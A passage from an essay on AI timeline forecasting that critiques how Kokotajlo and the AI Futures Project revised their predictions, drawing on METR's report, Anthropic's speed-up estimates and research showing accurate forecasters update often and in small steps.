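The December 2025 revision also mostly reflected corrections to the model. The test would count it as movement, but the fault it shows is publishing with more confidence than an unfinished model deserved, rather than overreacting to news.

That December, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and that he expected his next update to go in that direction. A forecaster who expects to revise a date in a particular direction should revise it now. He should have included his best guess of the change in the December forecast, though he may have wanted to wait until he knew how far to move.

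Mowshowitz similarly thinks many people revised their forecasts sharply in November because they had updated too little before. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz also thinks some people overshot. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

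In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied over 400,000 forecasts that people made on nearly 500 geopolitical questions in a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts. The least skilled tended either to confirm their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

A large change can still be right when a large piece of evidence arrives at once, and METR's access to Anthropic was unusual. News about geopolitics also tends to arrive more gradually than news about a company's unreleased models. But the AI Futures Project updates roughly once a quarter, and much of the evidence about Anthropic's pace came out between updates, in staff surveys and model documentation. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had adjusted their forecasts a little after each of those, they would have had less to change after METR's report.
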